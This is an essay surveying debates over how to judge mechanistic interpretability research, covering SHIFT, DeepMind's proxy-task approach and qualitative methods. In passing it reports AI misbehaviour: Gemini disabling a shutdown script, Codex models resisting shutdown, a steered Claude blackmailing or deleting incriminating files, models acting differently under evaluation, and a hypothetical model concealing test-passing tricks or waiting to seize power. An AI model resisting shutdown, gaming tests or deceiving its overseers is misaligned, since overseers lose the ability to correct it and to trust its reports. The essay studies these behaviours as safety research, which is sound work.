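Marks had run the random-weights check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with Aaron Mueller and David Bau. He described the result in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue by Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues. SAEs trained on a small language model with random weights looked much worse than those trained on the real one. Most of the random model's latents were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones each detected a single token, such as "man". When the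 researchers kept the real model's embedding layer, which turns each token into numbers before any other processing, they also found latents for groups such as "make", "makes" and "making". Adam Jermyn of Anthropic replied that his team had seen a similar drop in interpretability. But Greenblatt noted that Anthropic's automatic scores were about as high for the random network as for the real one, perhaps because a latent that detects a single token is easy to describe. SAEs did better on this check than the worst saliency methods, although some of their clearest latents may reflect little more than the vocabulary.

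Marks also worries that an insight may be true but unimportant. He imagines finding that a rare numerical error makes GPT-2's internal representation of the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times too large, a fact nobody could use. He worries too about insights that are real progress towards a goal that is still very far away. Neuroscientists have learned a great deal about the brain, and some have long hoped to develop a truth serum, but as far as Marks knows, nothing based on neuroscience works better than alcohol. It's hard to tell from the insights alone whether the field is one step from success or a hundred. A truth serum based on neuroscience that beat alcohol, even in an artificial test, would be some evidence that the field is close.

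How strong this evidence is depends on the baselines, as some invented numbers show. Suppose half of all proposed insights are real, and that a real insight leads to a win over the best baseline 30% of the time and an illusory one 3% of the time. After a win, the probability that the insight is real is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.03} \approx 91\%.$$

If the researcher overlooks the best baseline, both kinds of insight will win more often, say 40% and 20% of the time, and a win raises the probability only to 67%. A loss against the best baseline is much weaker evidence than a win, because most real insights lose too. It lowers the probability from 50% to about 42%. Marks's test is therefore better at confirming insights than at ruling them out, and one failure gives a researcher little reason to abandon an idea.

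### The objection from information theory

Marks ended his talk with imaginary conversations, set in 1955, between Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Cleo Craig, the head of AT&T, which owned the laboratory where Shannon worked. In the first, Shannon justifies his research as interesting, and in the second he says it has applications within information theory. Marks thinks that people in interpretability mostly give the first answer and that neither is good. He prefers a third answer, that Shannon can solve problems nobody else can, even if those problems are artificial.

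A commenter thought Shannon's first answer was the best of the three. Information theory became useful far outside its original field, and the commenter thought the theory's elegance was the best predictor of this. If so, a sponsor who insisted on a demonstration would have been looking at the wrong evidence.

Another participant replied that a single successful application is better evidence of broad usefulness than elegance is, because mathematics has many elegant structures with no known use. If a theory has gone a reasonable time without any application, its elegance isn't much reason to expect one. They accepted that once a theory has enough applications, one more may be weaker evidence than its elegance. On this view the first application matters most, and interpretability researchers are still looking for convincing ones.

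Marks's case is also strengthened by a difference that the comparison overlooks, which is that Shannon had proofs and interpretability researchers usually don't. Nobody needed an application to know that Shannon's theorems were true, and people had to rely on elegance only to predict whether they would matter. Without a proof, an elegant explanation of part of a neural network may be wrong, and the saliency maps showed that people can find a wrong explanation very convincing. The objection shows that a theory can be important before anyone has demonstrated a use for it, which Marks never denied.

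### What the rival methods may use

Marks describes three settings for a demonstration. In a fair fight, the rival methods are limited to the same data and model access as the interpretability method. In a no-holds-barred contest, they can also use anything a competent person could get, including newly collected or computer-generated data. A demonstration in the wild solves a problem that arose naturally. Marks loosely compares the three to Casper's top three tiers, although a fair fight requires good baselines and Casper's toy demonstrations do not.

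Marks asks only for fair fights, which he thinks provide most of the evidence that an insight is real. The other two settings also depend on which problems people are likely to face in practice, and he thinks researchers can settle part of that question by argument.

His own attempt at a fair comparison was SHIFT, a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to show that their work had a practical use. The task is to tell nurses from professors by their biographies. In the training data every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man, so a classifier can get every answer right by learning gender instead of profession. In the test data gender and profession are unrelated, so a classifier that used only gender would be right about half the time.

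Under the rules, researchers may use the labelled biographies, the language model, and ordinary text like the model's training data, but no biographies of male nurses or female professors. This excludes the standard ways to remove a misleading cue, which need examples where the cue suggests the wrong answer.

SHIFT starts from a linear probe trained on the biased biographies. The researchers estimate how much each SAE latent influences the probe's answers. A person then looks at what the most influential latents respond to and picks out those unrelated to profession, which here were mostly about gender. The researchers switch these latents off and can then retrain the probe on the same biased biographies, because the model now passes on less information about gender.

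Marks and his colleagues compared SHIFT with a concept bottleneck, a classifier that has to base its predictions on a list of human-readable concepts, and SHIFT did better. The concept bottleneck was the only other method they could think of at the time that worked under these rules.

In 2025 Tim Hua published a much simpler alternative to SHIFT in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*. He deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the remaining text. He also repeated SHIFT with only some of its 55 latents switched off, to see which ones mattered. All the probes in the table use Pythia-70M, a small language model. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession that a probe classified least accurately.

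| Method | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on biased data | 63% | |
| Switch off 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Switch off the 45 other latents | 84% | 58.5% |
| Switch off all 55 latents | 88.5% | 76% |
| Switch off all 55, then retrain (full SHIFT) | 93% | |
| Delete gendered words, probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | |
| Delete gendered words, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
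| Probe trained on balanced data | 93% | |

Ten latents at the embedding layer account for most of SHIFT's improvement before retraining. At that layer, the model hasn't yet combined a word with its context, so these latents can only detect individual tokens. Deleting gendered words from the text works about as well as the full method, even though Hua's list of words was not thorough. In one nurse's biography, deleting the listed words would remove "she" and "her" but leave "mother of two".

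The comparison is slightly uneven because SHIFT's probe read layer 4, where word deletion gets only 86.5%, six or seven points below SHIFT. The rules allow a probe at layer 1, but choosing the layer by its score on the balanced test would use information that the task is supposed to withhold. Even so, word deletion takes a few minutes, needs no SAE, and comes close to SHIFT's result and may match it.

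Hua blamed the dataset more than the method. He thought the dataset was too easy for results on it to show whether SHIFT works, and he wanted tests on concepts that matter for safety, such as the difference between doing what a person wants and doing what looks good to them.

Marks accepted the result. He replied that the experiment still showed that SHIFT works as intended, which was not certain beforehand, since switching off the latents might have left enough information about gender for the probe to find. But it no longer showed that SHIFT does better than other methods. He expected some people to say that word deletion is a trick that would fail on harder tasks, where there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail. Marks was less sure, because if SHIFT succeeded here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, it will probably fail wherever word deletion fails. He saw very weak evidence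 that SHIFT would do better than word deletion, partly because switching off only the later latents still helped, and he wanted someone to compare the two methods on other tasks.

Whether SHIFT wins therefore depends on the setting. Among methods following the same rules, it was the clear winner when compared only with the concept bottleneck, but no longer the clear winner once Hua added word deletion. Word deletion needs someone to list the words, so it would be ruled out if researchers also couldn't know in advance that gender was the misleading cue. SHIFT might then win again, since a person reading the latents could notice the problem. Marks mentioned this advantage but called it minor, and later said he was not sure that interpretability helps to discover such cues.

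If any method were allowed, anyone could collect or generate biographies of male nurses and female professors and train on those. Marks says SHIFT would certainly not beat that approach. A probe trained on balanced data gets 93%, the same as SHIFT, without requiring anyone to train an SAE or read its latents. The researchers created the perfect link between gender and profession themselves, so the experiment did not test SHIFT on a naturally occurring problem.

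There is also more than one way to make a comparison fair. *Pando*, a more recent benchmark, gives every method the same set of inputs. The paper contrasts this with AuditBench, another benchmark, where a method that only talks to the model had a large budget while the SAE method supplied results for just 50 fixed prompts. *Pando* acknowledges that comparing methods without equal inputs may make sense in practice, where people can use each tool however it works best.

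### Problems that behaviour does not reveal

SHIFT's difficulties raise the question of where interpretability can realistically beat other methods, which Marks took up in a second essay. Standard machine learning needs inputs and a way to judge the model's behaviour on them, such as labels, demonstrations or a grader's scores. Given both, training is very good at producing the behaviour people want. Marks therefore expects the best standard method to beat interpretability on problems that are easy to provoke and to detect from the model's behaviour.

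This rules out much of the field's work, including, according to Marks, sycophancy, resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and most accurate classifiers. He is also doubtful about steering vectors made from contrasting examples, because anyone who has the examples can train on them directly. One of Hua's suggestions was to use SHIFT to make reward models, which score answers during training, less sycophantic. By Marks's rule, SHIFT would have difficulty beating a baseline on that task.

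Marks counts a method as interpretability only if it relies on a person's understanding of the model's internal computation. A linear probe used purely as a classifier does not qualify, so he treats it as an alternative to interpretability. In his dispute with Google DeepMind over experiments in which probes beat SAEs, he therefore thinks the results count against interpretability as a whole more than against SAEs in particular.

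Marks sees better prospects where people can't judge the behaviour themselves. Suppose a model writes code that passes its tests by a trick, knows this, and won't admit it. If the trick is too subtle for reviewers to notice, they can't give the code the low score it deserves. A lie detector that worked on the model's activations could check the statement "this code contains no tricks". But in every study of this kind he knew of, asking the model whether a statement was true, with a well-chosen prompt, would have been a very strong baseline.

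In other cases the obstacle is getting the right data. Suppose someone wants to train a pneumonia classifier, but all the X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital and all those of healthy people come from another. The classifier may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Fixing the data could mean moving sick patients between hospitals, so a method like SHIFT might be more practical. A more worrying case is a model that behaves well until it is sure it has a real opportunity to seize power. Any opportunity that researchers fake might contain some sign that it is a test. If so, the model would behave exactly like a safe one on every input they can produce, but it may be thinking about whether it is being tested, and interpretability might detect that.

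Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He sees more value in controlling a known kind of thinking without data that isolates it. He doubts this requires a complete account of the model, and thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. The lack of clear wins is therefore more awkward for him than for someone who expects usefulness only after decades of basic science.

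Marks admits that he starts with a set of tools and looks for problems that suit them, whereas people normally start with a problem and look for the best tool. Casper might object that this leads researchers to pick problems because they are easy to study with the tools at hand. Marks's defence has to be that he states in advance why the usual methods should fail and then tests them against his own. That works only if researchers look hard for competing methods, and someone else found the best competitor to SHIFT. Outside research, Marks recommends trying to get better data before turning to interpretability.

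### Two challenges from 2023

Alignment researchers had raised the demand for comparisons before Marks's talk. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant began by saying that current work was not useful and seemed far from becoming so. Nanda disputed "far", because it is hard to predict where a new field will go, but he basically agreed that the work was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability.

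The sceptics called the research a reasonable bet, and one was happy with "industrial policy", meaning support for promising methods that cannot compete yet. But they cared about how the methods would eventually compare with others. One of them asked that any approach have either a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful or some supporting evidence, most simply improvement over time on a useful task. This test is more lenient than Marks's, because a method that still loses to its rivals in a fair comparison would pass if it were catching up.

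Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, also from 2023, arguing that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. For example, some people credit interpretability with showing that models can gain abilities suddenly during training. Segerie replied that researchers had discovered this by testing whether a model could copy random sequences, and that interpretability only showed which components appeared at the same time. He also noted that years of labelling neurons in image networks had not changed how anyone made those networks more reliable.

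Segerie warned readers that he had preferred to overstate his claims rather than spell out every exception, and he argued from examples instead of running comparisons. One of the sceptics in the dialogue thought he was too pessimistic about less ambitious ways of using a model's internals. Still, word deletion is the kind of result he would have predicted, and Marks concedes much of Segerie's point in his rule about visible behaviour.

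Segerie and Marks disagree most clearly about deception. Segerie wrote that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, it would far more likely have done so through ordinary prompting than through interpretability alone. Marks is most hopeful about using interpretability on models that behave well on every prompt anyone can think of, where prompting fails by definition, though interpretability might fail there too. As a proof of concept, he cites an exercise in which Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and had teams look for it. Some methods that used only the model's behaviour also worked well in that exercise.

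## Google DeepMind's case for research guided by proxy tasks

Marks's test helps show whether an insight about a network is real, but a real insight can still be useless. Neel Nanda and the interpretability team he leads at Google DeepMind tried to address both problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They had given up their earlier aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Instead, they would choose problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and measure their progress on today's models.

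### The argument and its premises

Like Marks, the team starts from the premise that researchers easily fool themselves. They can't yet test whether their methods work on the systems they are most worried about, because those systems don't exist and will probably differ from today's in many ways.

The team therefore wants each project to have a "North Star", a goal that would bring people closer to being ready for AGI. One example is to stop models from behaving differently during tests. The project also needs a proxy task, which researchers can attempt on a current model to measure progress towards that goal. In this example, they could take a model that already behaves differently in tests and try to make it stop. To check a proxy, they should ask whether success on it would make them more confident that they were closer to the North Star.

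The team says proxy tasks are extremely similar to Marks's downstream tasks. It adds the North Star because a downstream task can confirm an insight that is true but unimportant, and it uses the word "proxy" to remind people that the task is not the real goal. A proxy task can be as simple as predicting an intervention's effect, but the prediction has to be about more than interpretability concepts. For example, the team would not be very impressed to hear that a latent with a label about testing affects the model. It would be more impressed if steering with a vector made from prompts about testing led to more blackmail.

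The team says its case depends on two premises: that the main priority is making AGI go well, and that research should pay off within about ten years. It thinks either premise alone is enough to justify part of the approach. The ten-year limit doesn't depend on AGI arriving by then. The team thinks that long projects break down into shorter steps anyway, and that people make faster progress if they find out early whether a step worked.

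The argument also depends on today's models resembling the dangerous ones of the future, since otherwise success on a proxy would mean little. The team discusses this among the objections instead of listing it as a premise. The team expects that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will look roughly like current language models, and adds that anyone who expects something very different should be less excited about almost all empirical safety research.

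### Simple methods first

The team calls its rule for choosing tools "method minimalism". Researchers should start with the simplest methods that might work: prompting, steering, probing, and reading the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can also write the first words of the model's answer themselves, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. They should develop something more complicated only after these methods fail.

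In a companion post, the team lists problems it considers promising, such as working out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or merely confused. It had already tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. While Gemini was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal, the researchers warned it that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when they had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. They stopped there, without studying its activations. The same explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown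 even after this clarification.

The team distinguishes between focused and exploratory projects. In a focused project, researchers choose the goal and the proxy task first. For example, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. They used data in which every example had the cue, much like the biographies in Marks's SHIFT experiment, and their proxy task was to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the parts of the activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept.

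In an exploratory project, researchers follow their curiosity and look for a proxy task at the end. In one such project, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model, the version before reasoning training. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders its last steps. When the researchers wrote "Wait" for the base model, it could also reconsider fairly well. They guessed that the training had mostly taught the model when to use an ability it already had. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

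The team wants exploratory researchers to start in a setting that looks useful from several points of view and to set a time limit, ideally two weeks. If they still have no proxy task after a real effort, they should usually move on. The team doesn't count toy models or very small models such as GPT-2 small as useful settings, because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. Marks was more willing to accept such models.

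### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example comes from Anthropic, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. Its rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda's team concludes that interpretability researchers had repaired a broken test. It also notes that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, although the field had put enormous effort into SAEs. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called the method "incredibly stupid" and the work really impactful.

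Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a larger and less tidy set of experiments. The researchers wrote 100 artificial scenarios in which the model could gain something by misbehaving, for example by deleting evidence against itself. They then prepared fourteen vectors, ten of them from SAE latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference in activations between two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted one vector at a time, at every token.

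All the vectors made Claude mention testing less often. Their effect on misbehaviour was smaller and depended on the test:

| Test | Mentions being tested | Misbehaves, no steering | Misbehaves, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial scenarios | over 80% | 0% | mostly 0–5%, at most 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
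| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% | |

The first row is good evidence that the original 0% depended partly on something these vectors affect. Ten random SAE latents, applied at the same strength as the chosen ones, caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model was not enough. But 8% is the highest of fourteen results, so it is likely to be too high. Eight cases in 100 are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. This test can't distinguish the steered model from its predecessor.

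The 8% figure also doesn't measure how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary use. The scenarios were artificial, and the figure depends on the steering strength, which the researchers tuned to get large effects without making the output incoherent. The vectors might also encode more than evaluation awareness. If one partly encoded ethical behaviour, subtracting it would cause misbehaviour directly, even in a model that behaves just as well when nobody is testing it. Anthropic couldn't rule this out but thought it unlikely, because neither the prompts nor the latents referred to good or bad behaviour. In one scenario the steered model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually accompanies such an act, and Anthropic suggested that steering might have made it reason less well.

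Anthropic thought that Claude's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that this needn't involve strategic deception, because noticing a test might just remind the model of its principles. The research sabotage results suggest that much of the improvement was real, since even the steered model misbehaved far less than Claude Sonnet 4.

The card gives little support to the claim that SAE vectors did worse than the simple vectors. Anthropic gave all the SAE vectors the same length but scaled the prompt vectors separately, so it didn't compare the two kinds at equal strength, and its discussion doesn't rank them. It singled out one vector of each kind for causing several sorts of bad behaviour in longer conversations. SAEs had also helped to reveal the problem, because the researchers found four of the latents by looking for ones that became more active on such tests during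 training. Still, method minimalism favours the simple vectors even if both kinds work equally well, because anyone can write two short prompts, while training an SAE takes a lot of compute.

The example also supports simple methods more than it supports the team's advice to choose a proxy task at the start. According to the team, Lindsey's project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the model then blackmailed people more. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of focusing on them during the research. If his group had aimed for the highest rate of misbehaviour, a vector that simply made the model worse would have scored best.

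Evaluation awareness has since become more common. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) mention a study in which Gemini behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it thought the test was measuring its strategic ability. In that case, removing the awareness would lower the measured rate of bad behaviour. Researchers could check steering more rigorously on a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained several models to act differently in evaluations.

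### A year of improving reconstruction scores

The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, which it scored on how closely they reconstructed the activations with a given number of active latents. It hoped that SAEs would provide a readable description of any activation. After the first six months it had better scores and knew that SAEs still worked on very large models, but it had learned little about whether they could provide such a description. A perfect score would have been wonderful but seemed out of reach, and the team had no way to tell what a lower but still substantial error meant for what someone could do with an SAE.

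Practical tasks gave clearer results. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable latents would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also worked poorly for removing chosen knowledge from models, but they were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying why models make things up when they found latents that seemed to track whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents could make a model invent an answer where it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to a simple question. Nanda now thinks SAEs are "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that steering vectors and linear probes work better when researchers already know which concept they want.

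Better reconstruction may still be useful, since an SAE can't reveal a concept it fails to capture, and the team notes that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones miss. But the team couldn't judge from the scores whether such gains were worth the effort, so it decided to put less work into SAEs.

### Objections and replies

A proxy task can also mislead people. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to open admissions such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

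Some invented numbers show how a good proxy can wear out. Suppose half of all lie detectors would work on future models, and that 60% of those pass today's benchmark, compared with 10% of the rest. The probability that a detector works, given that it passes, is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.10} \approx 86\%.$$

After researchers have spent years tuning detectors to the benchmark, perhaps 95% of good detectors and 80% of bad ones pass. A pass then raises the probability that a detector is good from 50% to only 54%, even though scores have gone up.

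The team tells researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could go wrong, to test on other kinds of data, and to replace the proxy if it no longer tracks the North Star. It doesn't say who should do this, how often, or how to notice that a proxy has stopped tracking the North Star. In applied work, researchers can eventually compare the proxy with the task it stands for. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which could be checked because long prompts were available. Researchers can't make the same check on models that don't exist yet. They can reduce the risk by using several proxies with different weaknesses, but they may not learn that all of them were poor until they are relying on the results.

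Commenters on the post disagreed about where the best proxies come from. One preferred model organisms because future models may be scheming and well aware of their situation, and researchers can train some of those properties into a model now. Writing the first words of a model's answer makes today's models reveal secrets, but it may not work on a model that has learned to detect the technique. Nanda was happy to use model organisms for such narrow tests, but he doubted that researchers would learn much by exploring one freely and preferred a real case like Sonnet 4.5 when one was available.

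*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), including Nanda, supports his caution. They found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves traces in its activations that simple tools can read, so a method may find a planted flaw more easily than a natural one. This matters for benchmarks such as *AuditBench*, for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours.

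Others objected that the team was giving up. The team answered "maybe", since it has abandoned complete reverse-engineering, but it thinks this makes success at its real goal more likely. One commenter expected the team's way of choosing projects to steer people away from the most important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

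The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They want part of the field to keep doing it, but expect it to attract too many people because researchers enjoy it. They give no figures to support this, and they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Leo Gao defended the ambitious goal in a reply a few days later.

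A related worry is that understanding will be neglected even by researchers who still want it. Studying activations takes time, and if people judge a project only by whether it improves a score, they will drop explanations whenever a cruder method scores as well. The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding, as Anthropic's exercise with a hidden objective did. It considers comparisons with baselines crucial for a new method, but for a project that explains a behaviour, it accepts a nontrivial prediction that comes true instead. This standard is more lenient than Casper's rule. But the explanation still has to matter for safety, so the team's answer won't satisfy someone who thinks researchers can't know in advance which explanations will matter.

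### Judging research by actionability

In May 2026, Orgad, Barez and colleagues, a mostly academic group, proposed a broader standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call interpretability research actionable if its insights guide actions that serve some purpose outside interpretability. An action here is a decision that people would not otherwise have made. They grade research on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it shows that the action helps. A remark that some finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both, while a tested method of editing a model scores high.

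Orgad and colleagues complain that the field compares interpretability methods only with one another. Like Casper, they want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning. They partly blame incentives, since reviewers accept papers solely for proposing a new method and may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable.

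DeepMind's team judges research by its value for AGI safety, whereas Orgad and colleagues also have doctors, regulators and ordinary users in mind. For example, they want researchers to test with real doctors whether an explanation of a diagnosis improves their decisions. They count better model performance as a success too, although some safety researchers worry that it makes AI more dangerous. Orgad and colleagues also ask whether an explanation identifies the right mechanism, whether the finding carries over to other models, and whether an edit leaves unrelated behaviour alone. DeepMind's team puts less weight on mechanisms and is happy to use methods that don't involve looking inside the model.

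It is often hard to know what people would have decided without an insight. Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's audit of Claude as research with a concrete and well-tested use. The audit changed what Anthropic could report about the model, and Anthropic recommended auditing models' internals as a standard part of safety testing before release. Anthropic also concluded that the field needs more realistic tests, but Claude's remarks about being tested, in over 80% of the scenarios, were already evidence for that conclusion.

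### Results since the change of course

The clearest practical success is a set of probes that help to detect misuse of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues trained them to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The best were about as accurate as a separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Accuracy improved further when the probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, though the error bars were wide. The probes did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts. Google now uses probes of this kind in its public Gemini products.

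These probes beat a strong baseline on cost in a real application, which is what Casper had asked for. They don't explain anything, and Marks would not count them as interpretability. DeepMind's team agrees that using a model's internals for monitoring or control is different from understanding the model, but its work includes both.

Other projects, under the name model forensics, continue the kind of investigation the team carried out on Gemini's resistance to shutdown. Their premise is that a bad action doesn't prove bad intent, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists alarming behaviours that turned out to have harmless causes. *Why did my model do that?* studies models that reported wrongdoing, deceived people about sabotaged tests, cheated, or deliberately underperformed. *Model Incrimination* provides six environments in which others can practise telling malice from confusion.

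In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, rather than to later reinforcement learning. The researchers had expected otherwise and warn that the result may not hold for other models. According to Shah and Farquhar, the team has also built agents that look for differences in behaviour between two models, and colleagues have used these agents to see what their own safety techniques changed.

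The team hasn't abandoned SAEs either. Less than three weeks after the post, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools that outside researchers can use to study its open Gemma 3 models.

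## The case for qualitative and long-term interpretability research

Researchers who resist making benchmarks the main standard still want evidence, and several worry as much as Casper does about people fooling themselves. They argue that interpretability is too young for anyone to know what to measure, so benchmarks may reward the wrong thing. Some also think the most valuable discoveries will take years to become useful.

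### Networks as objects of natural science

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to biology after the invention of the microscope. Microscopes revealed cells, which led to a new science rather than just a more careful zoology. In 1839 Theodor Schwann claimed that cells are the basic unit of living things, that each is both a separate entity and a building block, and that they form much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two claims, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it was worth stating bold claims clearly even if some would fail. Their own three claims were that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

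The researchers tested the first claim most thoroughly on curve detectors, which are neurons in an image network that respond to curves at a particular angle. Images generated to activate one of these neurons contained curves, and so did the photographs that activated it most. Artificial curves also activated the neuron, while straight lines and sharp corners did not. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the neuron's activation gradually fell and the detector for the next angle became active. They could identify a method for detecting curves in the incoming weights, and they found that later neurons for circles and spirals used the detectors as expected. Finally, they set all the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

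The handmade neurons are probably the best of this evidence, because neurons built from a wrong account of the mechanism would be unlikely to reproduce the behaviour. Olah and colleagues admitted that the neurons might still respond to something else on rare occasions. None of this evidence involves a useful task or a rival method.

Olah and colleagues also explained why so few people worked this way. It is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network, so researchers tend to ask whether a method is useful instead of whether its claims are true. A claim about a tiny part of a network is much easier to refute. They hoped that people could eventually break down claims about a model's behaviour into claims about circuits.

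That hope is the weak point. When the article came out, a forum commenter worried that researchers would learn to explain 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% contained something dangerous, such as deception. Another commenter suggested rebuilding the network from only the parts people understood and measuring how much performance it lost. A large loss would count against the idea that circuits explain the network. The third claim also needed more support. Olah and colleagues had seen only a couple of simple features recur across several image networks, and they called this evidence anecdotal. If the claim were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

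The standards of natural science are also hard for interpretability to meet. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and no family clearly meets all three standards. SAEs fail on reproducibility, and explanations based on a model's attention patterns fail all three. The grades are for whole families, so a careful study like the one on curve detectors could do better than its family.

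### Striking patterns and misleading numbers

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), Olah and Jermyn argued that young sciences usually begin with qualitative discoveries and learn what to measure later. Someone had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells in cancer research. Chemists saw that each element gives off light in a distinctive set of spectral lines, but these only became a quantitative tool when Niels Bohr realised what they implied about electrons. Most researchers train in mature fields, where the right measurements are already settled, and Olah and Jermyn thought this could give them the wrong instincts for interpretability.

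Olah and Jermyn used Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same means, standard deviations and correlation, to show how much a summary number can hide. On a graph, one is a rough line, one is a smooth curve, and the other two each contain a single extreme point that distorts the result. Summary statistics had also misled Olah and Jermyn in their own work, when they tried a new penalty for training SAEs and the results looked promising until they inspected the features. They complained that papers often define a measure, claim that it captures some important property, and then measure it carefully without checking the claim.

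They also pointed out that a single number works best for choosing between a few known hypotheses. A physicist can design an experiment to test general relativity against one rival theory, but physicists in the 1800s could not have designed one to explain the Sun's energy, because nobody had thought of nuclear reactions. Olah and Jermyn believed interpretability was still at that stage, and that researchers needed richer observations to find out which hypotheses to consider.

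Their main test for such observations is the "signal of structure". A pattern counts as strong evidence if it is too detailed to be chance and could not have come from the instrument or any other source. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells pass, and so do the weights between curve detectors. Olah and Jermyn thought that evidence like this would hold up even if someone had cherry-picked it. If chance would produce a pattern in any one place with probability $p$, then a researcher who looks in $n$ independent places will find at least one false example with probability

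$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a modest pattern with $p = 1\%$, looking at 500 neurons gives a 99% chance of at least one false find. If $p$ is one in a trillion, looking at a million neurons gives a chance of only about one in a million. These numbers are invented, but they show why selection ruins the evidence from a modest pattern and hardly affects the evidence from an extremely unlikely one.

This answers part of Casper's charge of cherry-picking. One example can show that something exists, which was all Hooke needed. But it can't show how common the thing is, so it can't support *Zoom In*'s further claim that neurons, or other directions in a layer's activations, are typically understandable. Researchers need a representative sample to support that claim.

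Olah and Jermyn agreed that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work. They gave saliency maps as an example of weak qualitative work, since some mostly reflect the original image.

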